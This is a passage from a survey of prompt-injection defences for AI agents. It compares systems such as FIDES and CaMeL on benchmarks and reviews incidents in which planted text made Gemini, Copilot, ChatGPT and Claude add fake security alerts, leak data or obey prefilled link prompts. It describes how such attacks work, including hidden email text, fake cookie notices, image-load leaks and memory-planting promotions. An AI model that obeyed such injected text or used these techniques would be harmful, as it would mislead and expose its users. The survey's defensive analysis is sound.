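FIDES refused to follow payment instructions in files, as intended, but it let through user task 14, a banking task that it should have blocked. In that task, the user asks the agent to change their password if there has been a suspicious transaction. FIDES showed the planner the amounts and dates, which carried a trusted label, and hid the subject lines, which strangers can write. The planner classified one large payment as suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's subject line, the information most likely to explain it. This broke no rule, because nothing untrusted had influenced the decision.

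### AgentDyn: when the plan can't be written in advance

AgentDojo makes it fairly easy for a defence to do well by sticking to its initial plan. Li and colleagues built AgentDyn, released in February 2026, to remove that advantage. It has 60 user tasks in shopping, GitHub software projects and daily life. Pairing them with 28 attacker goals gives 560 attack cases. The tasks take 7.1 steps on average, compared with 3.5 in AgentDojo, and the agent chooses from about 33 tools instead of 20.

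Every delegated task requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction from someone else's content. For example, a bank may refuse a transfer above $500 until the agent enters a one-time code sent by email, or a friend may email to ask for a new light bulb and include the login for her shopping account. A fraudster's email would look much the same as the friend's, so a defence can't reject all such requests without also rejecting genuine ones.

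Li and colleagues tested ten defences. The results below are for GPT-4o, except those for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a model, based on Llama 3.3 70B.

| Defence | Method | Completed, no attack | Completed, under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 53.3% | 55.5% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user query after each tool call | 63.3% | 56.1% | 31.2% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text with delimiters | 55.0% | 52.2% | 27.6% |
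| ProtectAI | Filters suspected injections | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| PIGuard | Filters suspected injections | 10.0% | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| PromptGuard2 | Filters suspected injections | 60.0% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to resist injections | 55.0% | 53.4% | 9.0% |
| Tool Filter | Removes tools the task seems not to need | 8.3% | 4.9% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Fixes the program in advance and tracks data | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
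| Progent | Updates tool permissions during the task | 6.7% | 5.8% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | Plans in advance, then checks departures | 30.0% | 27.1% | 0.8% |

CaMeL completed no tasks on AgentDyn with any of the models tested, compared with the 77% that Narisetty and colleagues report for AgentDojo. AgentDyn's user queries don't give CaMeL's planner enough information to write the whole program. The zero attack success rate is not much of an achievement, since an agent that completes no tasks will rarely do what an attacker wants either.

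The other restrictive defences failed for related reasons. Tool Filter removed tools at the start that the agent needed later. Progent's mistakes in assigning permissions accumulated until it had blocked almost every useful tool. ProtectAI and PIGuard struggled to tell helpful instructions from malicious ones. DRIFT did best of the four defences that restrict tools or plans, because it can approve some steps that were not in its original plan.

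In the test that produced these figures, Li and colleagues told the agents not to request confirmation, because agents that stopped to ask often left the task unfinished. The agents therefore couldn't get help from the user. Approval alone would probably not have helped CaMeL, though, since a user can't approve a call that the program doesn't contain.

The attacks were also weak against newer models. Li and colleagues tailored some attacks to the scenarios and tried them on an undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. The model completed 68.2% of the tasks, and the attacks succeeded 3.0% of the time. A company might reasonably prefer the undefended model to a defended agent that completes no tasks, if a successful attack would do little damage. The undefended model would be a poor choice for handling large payments, especially as Li and colleagues concede that stronger attacks still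 need to be developed.

Li and colleagues count 6 AgentDojo tasks as needing dynamic planning, while Costa and colleagues call roughly 20 data-dependent. The counts seem to differ because they use different tests. Li and colleagues consider whether the agent can work out its actions from the user query before it calls any tool. Their example of a task that passes is paying a named bill, which always means reading a file and then sending money. Costa and colleagues consider whether one fixed sequence of calls is right whatever the data turn out to be.

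The two tests give different results for conditional tasks, such as the hotel booking that depends on a rating. No single sequence of actions works for both a good and a bad rating, so the task is data-dependent. But a planner can write the whole program in advance, with the booking inside an "if" statement. CaMeL can handle a choice between known actions but not an action first mentioned after the task has started, which also helps explain how it can do well on AgentDojo and fail completely on AgentDyn.

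### Agents that operate a computer screen

A planner could try to foresee surprises such as the one-time code and write a branch for each. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried this with computer-use agents, which click and type and normally look at a screenshot before every action. In their system, CaMeL-NOVA, the planner writes the entire branching program without seeing the screen. As the program runs, a separate vision model describes the screen, and another isolated model checks whether each description matches what the planner expected, such as a visible cookie notice. The true-or-false result selects the next branch.

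The programs average 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and 4 branches for those CaMeL writes for AgentDojo. Roughly half of the code the planner writes never runs.

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-NOVA keeps up to 57% of the performance of a leading model on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks. That figure is based on 109 automatically scored tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. CaMeL-NOVA solved 62 of these (56.9%) when given five attempts at each, and 31 (28.4%) when given one. A user who can't tell which of the five attempts worked gets a success rate closer to the lower figure.

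The defence also protects less than CaMeL does with ordinary tools. A policy can check an email's recipient, but a click is only a pair of coordinates, and the same click might log in or delete a file depending on what is on the screen. Foerster and colleagues therefore left out data policies and kept only the protection against added steps.

In an attack called branch steering, the attacker adds no steps to the agent's program but misleads the vision model about which existing branch applies. In one example, an advertisement contains a fake cookie notice. The planner has already written a branch for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. Checking the page's underlying code stopped attacks that used simple banners but not more elaborate ones. A second model also struggled to distinguish fake notices from real ones without disrupting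 normal use.

### Designs that recover some of the lost tasks

Rearranging a system can reduce the amount of data that labels contaminate. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) simulated teams of agents carrying out tasks of up to 20 tool calls, without using a language model. Some calls introduced a sensitive label, which spread to every agent that handled the data. The paper measured the share of calls that introduced the label or ran under it, as a stand-in for the work a policy might block.

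Teams in which more agents could communicate directly did better, because fewer intermediaries picked up the label. Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents also helped. But labels spread even when agents had exactly the direct links the task required. Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a way to relax labels. Their simulation probably overstates the problem for FIDES, which can hide labelled data in variables, but hiding doesn't help when the planner has to read the data.

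*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, an extension of FIDES that relaxes labels by asking the user. The paper objects to the usual way of measuring how much flow-based defences limit agents, which compares a defended agent working alone with an undefended agent that may do anything. Many real products instead ask for approval before every consequential action, so the paper proposes counting the tasks an agent completes with at most *k* human interventions. On this measure, flow-based defences save users work. With *k* = 0 and OpenAI's o3-mini model, an ordinary agent that needs approval for every consequential action completed 24.3% of AgentDojo's tasks, while FIDES completed 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%.

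Prudentia reduces how often the user has to intervene, partly by telling the planner about the labels and policies so that it can avoid reading untrusted text unnecessarily. When the planner does need to read such text, it can ask the user to endorse it first. In an example from Kolluri and colleagues, an email contains a ten-item to-do list. If the user endorses the email once, the agent can complete the list without asking for what might otherwise be ten separate approvals. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 interventions across the benchmark's completed tasks, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. It completed 73.2% of tasks, and FIDES completed 75.7%.

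Endorsing the whole list once saves approvals but removes a later check. If one of the ten items is fraudulent, the endorsement covers it too, whereas separate approvals would at least have shown the user that action on its own. Kolluri and colleagues counted interventions in runs without attacks and assumed that the user would approve them, so their results don't measure how often people would endorse a bad list.

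Prudentia also blocked every attack on WASP, a benchmark for agents that browse the web, without asking the user anything. Attacks hijacked an undefended agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and website. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post. Both are data-independent, so the result provides no evidence about delegated tasks.

Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, propose a design that relies less on endorsing whole texts. To read something untrusted, the agent creates a temporary copy of itself, which the system discards afterwards. The copy can return only values of a kind fixed beforehand, such as a number within a range or an item from a list. An agent handling public bug reports might get back a ticket number, a severity level and the name of the affected component. If a later action needs permission, a person or an automated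 authority can approve that exact call once, without relaxing the rules for anything else.

On Bench-Corp, a set of 20 multi-step office scenarios, APPA completed 88% to 90% of runs, depending on the model, and no attack succeeded in 600 runs. Removing the temporary copies reduced completion from 88% to 56.5% with GPT-5.6 Luna. Two versions of FIDES completed 36% to 46% and let 26% to 35% of attacks through. This comparison is weak evidence of how FIDES performs in general, because Kravchenko and colleagues configured both versions themselves, without rules for several constraints the scenarios test, such as the exact recipient of a message.

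APPA's restricted outputs have the same weakness as FIDES's yes-or-no answers. Kravchenko and colleagues acknowledge that a manipulated copy can return a value that is permitted but false. For example, a malicious bug report could cause the copy to mark it as critical, and that value would pass the format check. Whoever deploys the system has to decide whether to trust the value.

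## False content that changes no action

A false value can do harm even if the agent never acts on it, because the agent may pass it on to the user. Suppose the owner of the small firm no longer trusts the agent with payments and asks it only to list this week's invoices, with amounts and account numbers. The forged invoice for £2,400 is in the inbox, so the forger's account appears on the list. The owner then logs in to the bank and pays the invoice. FIDES's strict rule would have stopped the agent from sending that money, but it doesn't apply to payments the owner makes.

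In a text-to-text attack, planted content changes what the agent says but not which actions it takes or where data go. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the CaMeL paper explicitly lists such attacks among those the system does not try to stop. Narisetty and colleagues expect this gap in protection to grow as people act on more text written by agents.

### How a false answer reaches the user

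An email summary in FIDES could go wrong like this:

1. The user asks for a summary of an email from outside the company.
2. The agent reads the email into a variable, which FIDES labels untrusted.
3. An isolated model summarises it. The email contains a planted instruction to add a false security warning, and the model obeys.
4. FIDES stores the summary in a new variable, also labelled untrusted.
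5. The planner replies to the user and includes that variable.
6. The user believes the warning and calls the phone number in it.

No step broke a rule. The planner never read the email and called only two tools, one that reads mail and one that passes text to the isolated model. The reply went to the user, who is allowed to see everything in it. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so FIDES checks its policies only before tool calls. They note that a designer who disagrees could also check the final reply.

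Training the isolated model to ignore planted instructions would help with the false warning but not with the forged invoice, which contains no instruction. When the model copies the forger's account number into the owner's list, it is doing what the owner asked.

### Text-only attacks in the FIDES results

AgentDojo includes attacks of this kind. In one travel task, the attack succeeds if planted text gets the agent to strongly recommend a particular hotel. When Costa and colleagues corrected the benchmark's scores, they did not count such cases as real injections. They grouped these cases separately from the calls that the policy had blocked and from the actions it allows, such as creating a calendar event with no participants.

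They leave the text-only cases undefended because the planner's steps stay the same and no confidential data leaks. A policy could keep all untrusted text out of answers, but they expect that to make the agent much less useful. They also point out that the text keeps its untrusted label, so an interface could show the label to the user or block the text.

The exclusion probably makes no difference to FIDES's own score. With policies on, AgentDojo counted three successful attacks against it, all in Slack, whereas the hotel recommendation is a travel task. The exclusion matters more for the planner that never reads the contents of its variables. AgentDojo counted 14 travel successes against that planner with policies on, and Costa and colleagues accepted none. The planner can't obey text it never sees, so most of the 14 were probably changes to the answer. Its standing instructions are to show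 the user information by naming a variable in the reply. If the interface then fills in the contents, the user reads the planted sentence.

It is fair to exclude these cases from a test of whether FIDES enforces its policies, since those policies don't cover the text of answers. Costa and colleagues disclosed the corrections and also applied them to the undefended agent, whose travel count fell from 19 to 11. But they also make the broader claim that FIDES stops all prompt injection attacks in the benchmark. The attacker in the hotel task wanted a recommendation, so the attack succeeds if the agent gives one. Separate scores for actions and answers would have been clearer. A company choosing an email summariser mostly needs the score for answers, which the corrected totals leave out.

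### Judgment integrity

Judgment integrity, one of the four properties that Qu and colleagues propose, covers some of these attacks. Let *q* be the user's query, *d* the untrusted data the agent has to read, and *J*(*q*, *d*) the decision it reaches, such as a score or a ranking. Let δ be text that an attacker adds, and *d* ⊕ δ the data with that addition. The addition is task-irrelevant if it doesn't change the answer a correct reasoner would give. Judgment integrity requires that

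*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*) for every task-irrelevant δ

Suppose a conference uses an agent to score papers out of ten, and the agent gives one paper a 5. The paper's authors then add a sentence claiming that leading experts admire it. The research hasn't changed, so the score should still be 5. If it rises to 8, the agent has violated judgment integrity. A flow-based defence would not detect this, because the agent has only read a file and returned a number.

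The table shows what the condition requires for several additions to the same paper.

| Text added to the paper | Correct score | What the condition requires |
|---|---|---|
| Praise from unnamed experts | Stays at 5 | The agent's score stays the same |
| A hidden instruction to give a high score | Stays at 5 | The agent's score stays the same |
| A real experiment that supports the result | Rises | Nothing |
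| An invented experiment that supports the result | Rises, if the reasoner has only the paper to go on | Nothing |

The invented experiment is a lie about something relevant, so the condition does not protect against it. If the correct reasoner were instead assumed to know that the experiment never took place, the lie would count as irrelevant and the score would have to stay at 5. But the agent could meet that condition only if it also knew the experiment was invented, which it can't learn from the paper.

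The condition is hard to enforce even for empty praise. Checking it requires comparing two runs of the agent, with and without the addition, but a system in use receives only the paper as submitted and can't make a clean copy unless it knows which sentences to remove. Researchers can make the comparison in a test because they write the additions themselves, but they can try only a limited number, and the condition covers every possible addition.

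Relevance also depends on the query. If a shopping agent is ranking two kettles and one seller's page says that its kettle is a bestseller, that claim shouldn't affect the ranking for a user who wants the kettle that will last longest, but it should for a user who wants the most popular one. A judge would have to make this distinction for every sentence on the page. Doing so reliably requires working out how a correct reasoner would rank the kettles, so the judge could rank them itself.

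Qu and colleagues explain why the techniques behind CaMeL and FIDES don't carry over. A system can stop untrusted text from influencing the choice of tool, but a model reviewing a paper has to read it, because the paper is the evidence. None of the eleven defences they assess fully enforces judgment integrity. They rate CaMeL as giving no protection. They rate five others as giving partial protection, largely because these filter out some planted text or have rules against it.

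They also respond to the objection that the property is too vague to be useful. They concede that it is harder to formalise than their other properties, but argue that stating it makes a neglected gap visible. That seems reasonable for research, where the equation gives a usable test once people agree on a list of irrelevant additions. But an agent that gave every paper a 5 would satisfy the property, so it is a poor guarantee for a buyer.

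### Summaries that carried phishing

*Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, 2025) describes a working attack of this kind on Google's assistant, which a researcher had reported to 0DIN, Mozilla's bug bounty programme. The attacker hides an instruction in an email in white or zero-size text. When the recipient asks Gemini to summarise the email, the summary includes a false warning that the user's password has been stolen, with a phone number to call. The email needs no link or attachment, so filters that look for those find nothing. Google replied that it was strengthening its defences and had seen no evidence of attackers using the method, according to TechBriefly's *how hackers can weaponize geminis summary feature* (2025).

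*CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, by the security company Permiso, describes a similar flaw in Microsoft's Copilot. The result depended on where the user asked for the summary. Outlook's summary button refused when the planted instruction was obvious, but became less predictable when the instruction was in a longer, more natural email. Copilot in Teams was the most likely to add the attacker's text to an otherwise normal summary. Permiso reported the flaw on 23 January 2026, and Microsoft finished releasing its fixes on 11 March.

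Permiso attributes the danger to what it calls trust transfer. Users have learned to be suspicious of emails, but they tend to treat an assistant's summary as coming from the system. Andi Ahmeti, who found the flaw, told Underhill (*Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, 2026) that the same text became much more convincing once it appeared in the assistant's interface. This account is plausible but rests on a researcher's impression rather than an experiment with users.

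In some of Permiso's tests, Copilot also looked up recent Teams messages and put details from them into the attacker's link, so that one click by the user could send them out. CaMeL should prevent this leak, because a plan for summarising an email has no step that searches Teams, but it would not prevent the false warning, which needs no extra step. The official severity rating also gives more weight to the leak. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) lists the flaw at 7.1 out of 10, with a high impact on confidentiality and a low one on integrity.

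Attackers can use web pages in the same way. Permiso's *ChatGPhish* (May 2026) planted text in a page and asked ChatGPT to summarise the page. The answer contained a normal summary followed by a fake account alert with a working link. In other versions the alert contained a QR code, which moves the victim to a phone and bypasses link checks on the computer. OpenAI closed the first report as not reproducible and later marked a more detailed one as a duplicate.

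ChatGPT also loaded images from the attacker's server as soon as it displayed the answer. Without the user clicking anything, the request revealed their IP address, their browser and when the answer appeared. Displaying a reply can therefore send data out. The FIDES experiments had a rule that treats an untrusted link in an outgoing message as a possible leak. A designer could apply the same rule to replies by blocking remote images and keeping untrusted links unclickable.

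These demonstrations show that the attacks can work, but not how often they do or how many people act on the result. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found real phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants.

Figueroa recommends stripping out invisible text, which would stop the version of the attack used on Gemini. It would not stop the attack in *Fake Email Thread Tricks AI Summarizer Without Hidden Text* (Ahmed, 2026), which fooled the summariser with a made-up email conversation in visible text.

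### Showing where the text came from

Interfaces could show users which parts of an answer came from outside sources. Costa and colleagues suggest displaying the untrusted label. Figueroa recommends separating the assistant's own text from quoted material and letting users ask why a line is there.

FIDES is well suited to this because its planner can reply with a variable in place of the email's text. The interface could show the variable's contents in a box marked with the sender's address and keep the assistant's own words outside it. A false warning in Google's name would then appear as part of a stranger's email. The interface would draw the box using labels that the system tracks outside the model, so planted text could not remove it. This would counter much of the trust transfer that Permiso describes.

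However, the user can't tell from the box whether its contents are true. The owner who sees the forger's account number marked "from an email" learns little, because the supplier's real number would have the same mark. If someone mostly asks for summaries of outside mail, nearly every answer will come in a box, and they may soon stop noticing the boxes.

Citing sources more precisely would help in some cases. If each sentence in a summary linked to the passage behind it, a user who followed the link from a false warning would find no visible text there, which ought to raise suspicion. But if a model creates the links, planted text may influence them as well as the summary. Links also can't reveal an omission. Planted text in an email could make the isolated model leave out a payment deadline, and every remaining sentence would still link to the correct passage.

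A designer could also limit what an answer can contain by using FIDES's fixed output types. If the owner needs only the sender, amount and due date of each invoice, the model could fill in those fields and write no free text. The date field could still contain a false date, but not a fake security alert. Fixed fields would work badly for the many users who want a summary because they don't know in advance what an email is about.

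### Auditing the answer

Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, propose an output audit that checks each answer, before the user sees it, for phrases that try to override the agent's instructions, suspicious web addresses, and contradictions with the agent's task. Their example is a PDF containing an instruction to forward the file to an outside address. A summary could repeat that instruction to an employee, who might follow it. Figueroa suggests a simpler filter for phone numbers, web addresses and urgent security language.

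Either check could have caught some of the fake alerts described above. But Figueroa's filter would also flag an accurate summary of a real bank message, which might well contain a phone number and an urgent request.

Tallam and Miller did not test their audit. They support it by noting that language models score above 90% on benchmarks such as MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Those scores are relevant to spotting contradictions, but they don't measure whether a model can recognise suspicious addresses or catch attackers who adjust their wording to pass the check.

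If attacks were rare, even an audit with 90% accuracy would give mostly false warnings. Suppose one summary in 1,000 contains planted text, and the audit is right 90% of the time on both good and bad summaries. Among 1,000 summaries, it would wrongly flag about 100 good ones and have a 90% chance of catching the bad one. Fewer than 1% of its warnings would be correct, so users would have good reason to ignore them.

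An audit that checks a summary against the full email will not catch the false warning, because the attacker put that warning in the email. Checking only against the text a human reader can see would expose a hidden warning, but not a visible one. If the audit uses a language model, that model also has to read text the attacker has shaped, and Narisetty and colleagues point out that a model used as a guard can itself be manipulated by an injection.

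None of these checks would stop the owner's list of invoices. It contains no link or urgent language, it agrees with the emails in the inbox, and it is what the owner asked for. To find the forged account, the audit would need something to compare it with, such as a record of the supplier's real account.

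## When the user's own query is harmful

In the examples so far, the forged invoice reached the agent through the inbox, and flow-based defences labelled its contents untrusted. Suppose the firm's owner instead copies the email's text into the chat and asks the agent to pay the bill. The forger's account number is now part of the user query, which FIDES treats as trusted, so the strict rule that previously blocked the payment now allows it.

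An agent has to take instructions from someone, and the user is the obvious choice. But the query may contain text the user didn't write, or the user may want to harm somebody else. Better labels for where text came from can help when a stranger wrote part of the query, but not when the user is the one attempting fraud.

### How one wrong label spreads

FIDES treats combined data as untrusted if any part of it is untrusted (T ⊔ U = U), so a query that mixes typed words with text pasted from an outside email should be untrusted. But Costa and colleagues assume that all user messages are trusted, so the system computes T ⊔ T = T. Anything the planner derives from the query alone is then trusted too, and every later integrity check gives the wrong result even though it works as designed.

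| | Forged invoice in the inbox | Forged invoice pasted into the query |
|---|---|---|
| Label on the account number | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Who reads the text | The isolated model | The planner |
| Strict payment rule | Blocks the payment | Allows the payment |
| Extra request to save the account as the supplier's default | Stays out of the plan | May become part of the plan |

The trusted label covers all of the pasted invoice, including any line at the bottom that the owner never read, and anything the agent might do with that text. It is fair to say that the owner endorsed the payment by pasting the invoice and asking for it to be paid, but that endorsement doesn't extend to other actions.

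Some checks still work when the pasted text has the wrong label. If the text asks the agent to send the customer list to an outside address, the list still has its own label for who may read it, and FIDES's strict rule about readers would block the message. The looser rule used in the experiments would allow it, because the decision to send appears to come from the user.

Pasting confidential text into a query can also leave it unprotected. Costa and colleagues assume that user messages are public as well as trusted, so a pasted contract would carry no limit on who may see it.

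Some research on prompt injection doesn't cover harmful user queries. *SecPO* (2026), which trains models to resist injections, assumes a benign user in a malicious environment and puts malicious users out of scope. It also assumes that planted text can't escape from the data into the trusted prompt, but a benign user can break this assumption by pasting a forged invoice into the prompt.

### Links that fill in the prompt

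Most major assistants accept links that open a chat with a prompt already filled in, so whoever writes the link also writes the user query.

In 2025, ChatGPT submitted such prompts as soon as the page opened, according to *OpenAI ChatGPT Prompt Injection via ?q= Parameter in Web Interface* (2025) by the security company Tenable. Tenable reported the problem to OpenAI on 15 April. OpenAI had released a fix to everyone by 30 April, but Tenable found on 6 May that the problem persisted. In July, OpenAI added protections based on a browser header that shows whether a request came from another site.

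Varonis reported three flaws of this kind in Microsoft's Copilot in 2026. Its *Reprompt* (2026) describes a link that made the personal version send a user's data to an attacker, even after the user had closed the chat. SearchLeak followed in June and affected the business version. Varonis found that Copilot treated text in a search link as a prompt. The Next Web reports that Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers.

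In Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), Copilot ran a prompt contained in a link as if the user had typed it, with access to the user's connected mail, files and calendar. Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, and Microsoft released patches on 18 August 2026. Varonis saw no evidence that attackers had used the attack.

Anthropic's Claude had similar problems. In March, *Claudy Day* (Luz, 2026) reported that a link could fill Claude's text box with an ordinary prompt and instructions that the user couldn't see. When the user pressed Enter, Claude received both. The hidden instructions could make Claude search past conversations and upload what it found to the attacker's account. Anthropic fixed the hidden-text flaw.

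In July, *PromptFiction* (Luz, 2026) described a link that made the Claude Desktop app act without anyone pressing send. Anthropic changed the app so that the user must now send the prompt. This is an improvement, but the earlier Claudy Day attack worked on people who did press send. The fix helps only if the text box shows the entire prompt and the user reads it.

A flow-based defence might have limited some of these attacks even if the query was mislabelled. The Copilot attacks were meant to leak private data, which a strict rule about who may read the data would have blocked. That rule would not have stopped a harmful action that leaks no data, such as deleting a file.

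Companies already use pre-filled prompts on ordinary users. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to plant promotions in an assistant's memory. All the companies were real businesses. Many of the prompts were behind buttons that offered to summarise a page. They asked for the summary and also told the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools make such buttons easy to add. Microsoft says the prompts' effectiveness varied between assistants and over time.

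Memory can carry a wrong label into later conversations. If an assistant saves a promotion from a query wrongly labelled as trusted, and keeps the label, the promotion will still count as trusted when the user next asks which product to buy. Narisetty and colleagues treat stored memory as an untrusted source, which limits the damage but also means that preferences the user really did set can't support a consequential action.

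Attackers can also get users to paste harmful text themselves. Jordà (2025), in *OpenAI Atlas Omnibox Prompt Injection*, tested ChatGPT Atlas, a browser with a built-in agent whose address bar accepts both web addresses and instructions. When text resembled an address but wasn't a valid one, Atlas passed it to the agent as the user's own request. Fortune (2025) reports another demonstration against Atlas, in which a button on a web page secretly changed what the user would later paste.

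### Labelling text by how it arrived

The remedy that best fits a flow-based defence is to label each part of the query by its source. Jordà suggests marking which words the user typed and which came from a link. Varonis recommends that vendors treat pre-filled prompts as untrusted throughout the agent's work.

Prompts that come from links are the easy case because the application knows their source. The application could label the entire prompt untrusted until the user endorses it. In the meantime, the agent could still summarise a page but not make a payment.

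Files the user uploads are harder to handle. Tallam and Miller propose giving values from these files a separate label, so that policies could keep them out of irreversible actions unless someone with the necessary privileges grants an exception. *Render Before Reading* (2026) treats user-supplied documents as untrusted, even ones the user wrote, because the system generally can't verify where they came from. Its defence turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it, since models respond differently to instructions in images.

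An application can also detect when a user pastes text and label that text untrusted, whatever its content. This would help against the button that changes the clipboard. But the application can't tell who wrote the text, so it would give a paragraph from the user's own notes the same label as the forger's email.

Text isn't reliably trustworthy just because the owner typed it, either. If the owner copies the forger's account number from a printed invoice into the chat, a system that trusts typed text will accept it. The label would correctly record that the owner typed the number, but not that it came from the forger.

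Even a correct label only gets the pasted invoice treated as it was in the inbox, where the strict payment rule blocks both real and forged invoices. If the owner pastes a list of jobs and asks the agent to do them all, that is a delegating query.

The system should also treat unlabelled data as untrusted by default. Narisetty and colleagues report that the deployed form of FIDES trusts data that developers forgot to label. Text can enter an assistant through links, files, the clipboard and dictation, so developers could easily overlook one of these routes. If unlabelled data were untrusted, the mistake would block some legitimate work and users would notice, but if they were trusted, it might go unnoticed until an attack.

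### Screening the query for attacks

Tallam and Miller also propose a gateway that examines each query before the planner reads it. The gateway checks the reputation of any web addresses, flags phrases that try to override earlier instructions, and measures how statistically unusual the text is. They report that this takes less than five milliseconds in internal tests but don't say how many attacks it catches. To show how serious the threat is, they say more than 30% of users click on harmless-looking links. They cite a 2007 comparison of machine-learning methods for detecting phishing, which is an unlikely source for a click rate.

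The gateway would probably let through most of the promotional prompts that Microsoft found. They pointed to the websites of real businesses and used ordinary marketing language, and none of the examples Microsoft published contains a command to ignore an earlier instruction.

It could also flag words such as "remember", but people legitimately ask assistants to remember things. Microsoft's search looks for such words only inside links that open an AI assistant. That should give fewer false alarms, because users rarely make their own requests to remember something through a link. Much of the useful information is therefore about how the prompt arrived, which a label could record without any screening.

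A gateway that examines only the user query would also miss part of Reprompt. The prompt in the link only started the attack. The attacker's server sent further instructions as Copilot replied, and the gateway would never see them. Varonis points out that nobody could tell from the first prompt which data the attacker would take. A flow-based defence would at least label the later instructions untrusted, because they arrive as web content.

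Screening requires the system to recognise an attack by its wording, which flow-based defences were built to avoid. When the user's words and the attacker's words carry the same trusted label, the system can distinguish them only by content. It therefore needs a detector, and attackers can adjust their wording until the detector misses the attack.

Detectors have a poor record against attackers who do this. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which Attention Tracker separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks but missed 69% of injections on another set of tasks. It missed all of them once the attackers added a few separator symbols. Tallam and Miller themselves say that filters for known patterns block fewer than 30% of new jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

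Even a good detector gives only a probability. Suppose it catches 90% of attempts and an attacker sends 20 different versions. If the results are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88

The planner will treat whichever version gets through screening as the user's own request. Screening adds little overhead and would stop some careless attacks, so it may be worth having, but it can't restore the guarantee the system lost when it applied the wrong label.

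### When the user is the fraudster

The forger could also ask their own agent to copy the supplier's invoice, put in the forger's account number and email the result to the firm. CaMeL's planner would turn this request into a program, as it would for any other user. The policy would allow the email because the recipient's address comes from the trusted query, the invoice comes from the forger's own files, and no outsider has added a step.

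The formula for a policy's verdict, *f*(tool, labels, matches), has no term for harm to the email's recipient, and it includes the firm only as a recipient. If the real supplier changed banks and asked an agent to send a corrected invoice, that email would get the same verdict as the forger's unless one of the policy's lists distinguished the two senders.

An employer could write rules that protect outsiders, such as a limit on how many strangers an agent may email in a day. Such rules might restrain a dishonest employee who can't change them, but not a forger who sets up the agent and writes its rules.

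The owner who pastes a forged invoice and the forger both send the agent a harmful query, but only the forger intends harm. The owner would cancel the payment if someone pointed out the wrong account number, so a request for approval might stop it. The forger already knows what the email will do and will approve sending it. The user therefore can't be the one who decides whether a query is misuse.

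The query may not reveal which kind of user wrote it. Someone who asks an agent to send £2,400 to a new account could be moving stolen money, falling for a fraud or paying a builder.

### What refusal training can see

Providers train models to refuse harmful requests. This can work even when the query is fully trusted, because refusal depends on what the user wants rather than on the labels. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, call this protection brittle because people have found many ways around it.

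Flow-based defences could make refusal harder, because hiding data from the planner can remove the evidence that would have led it to refuse. For example, a user might ask an agent to send the message in one file to the address in another, once an hour. CaMeL's planner never receives the contents of either file, so it can't detect that the message is a threat. FIDES would also hide the message if the file were labelled untrusted.

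An isolated model might read the message, but only if the plan includes that step, and its task would be to extract or summarise text. A separate monitor could detect misuse if it had access to the hidden contents as well as the agent's actions.

### A harmful task in innocent parts

A user can also avoid a refusal by splitting a harmful goal *h* into requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ that together achieve *h*, though no single *q*ᵢ does. Pramod and colleagues call this a decomposition attack.

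The forger could ask, in separate queries, for a list of the firm's suppliers, a copy of an invoice's layout, a change of bank details and an email to the accounts department. A bookkeeper might have a good reason to ask for any of these. A model that judges each query on its own must give the forger and the bookkeeper the same answer. If it refused every change of bank details, no supplier could use it to tell customers about a new account.

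Flow-based defences don't help connect the requests, because each is a trusted query that produces a valid plan. The record of past actions that Costa and colleagues suggest could preserve the sequence, but someone would still need a rule for identifying fraudulent sequences.

Reading the whole conversation often helps to identify a harmful query. A request for an invoice template looks more suspicious if the user has just asked which firms pay without checking. But the forger's requests are harmful because the forger doesn't work for the supplier, and the forger can make every request without mentioning that.

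### How well monitors catch misuse

A misuse monitor is a second system that reads an agent's conversations and flags harmful ones. Pramod and colleagues tested 17 versions on about 6,200 transcripts. The part that tests decomposition, where a user splits a harmful task into smaller requests, has 582 harmful and 583 benign conversations, each with 3 to 13 user requests. The harmful tasks come from DecomposedHarm, which Chen and colleagues adapted from the 2024 benchmark AgentHarm. Google's Gemma 4 wrote the agent's replies and simulated its tools.

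Pramod and colleagues also measured whether a monitor raised its first flag at a useful time. They define a harm window that opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one transcript, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25, collects the passwords that come back, and sends the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the user before the agent had done anything wrong, while one at message 71 would come too late to protect the data.

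If *t*\* is the message where the monitor first raises a flag, and *W* is the harm window, the aim is to maximise

P(*t*\* is in *W*, given a harmful conversation)

while flagging at most 10% of benign conversations. The table gives results for four monitors that also ran on Gemma 4. Each column uses the threshold that gives the best result within that limit.

| What the monitor reads | What it rates | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside the harm window |
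|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message | The agent's action | 78.4% | 33.4% |
| The whole conversation so far | What the tasks add up to | 95.6% | 16.6% |
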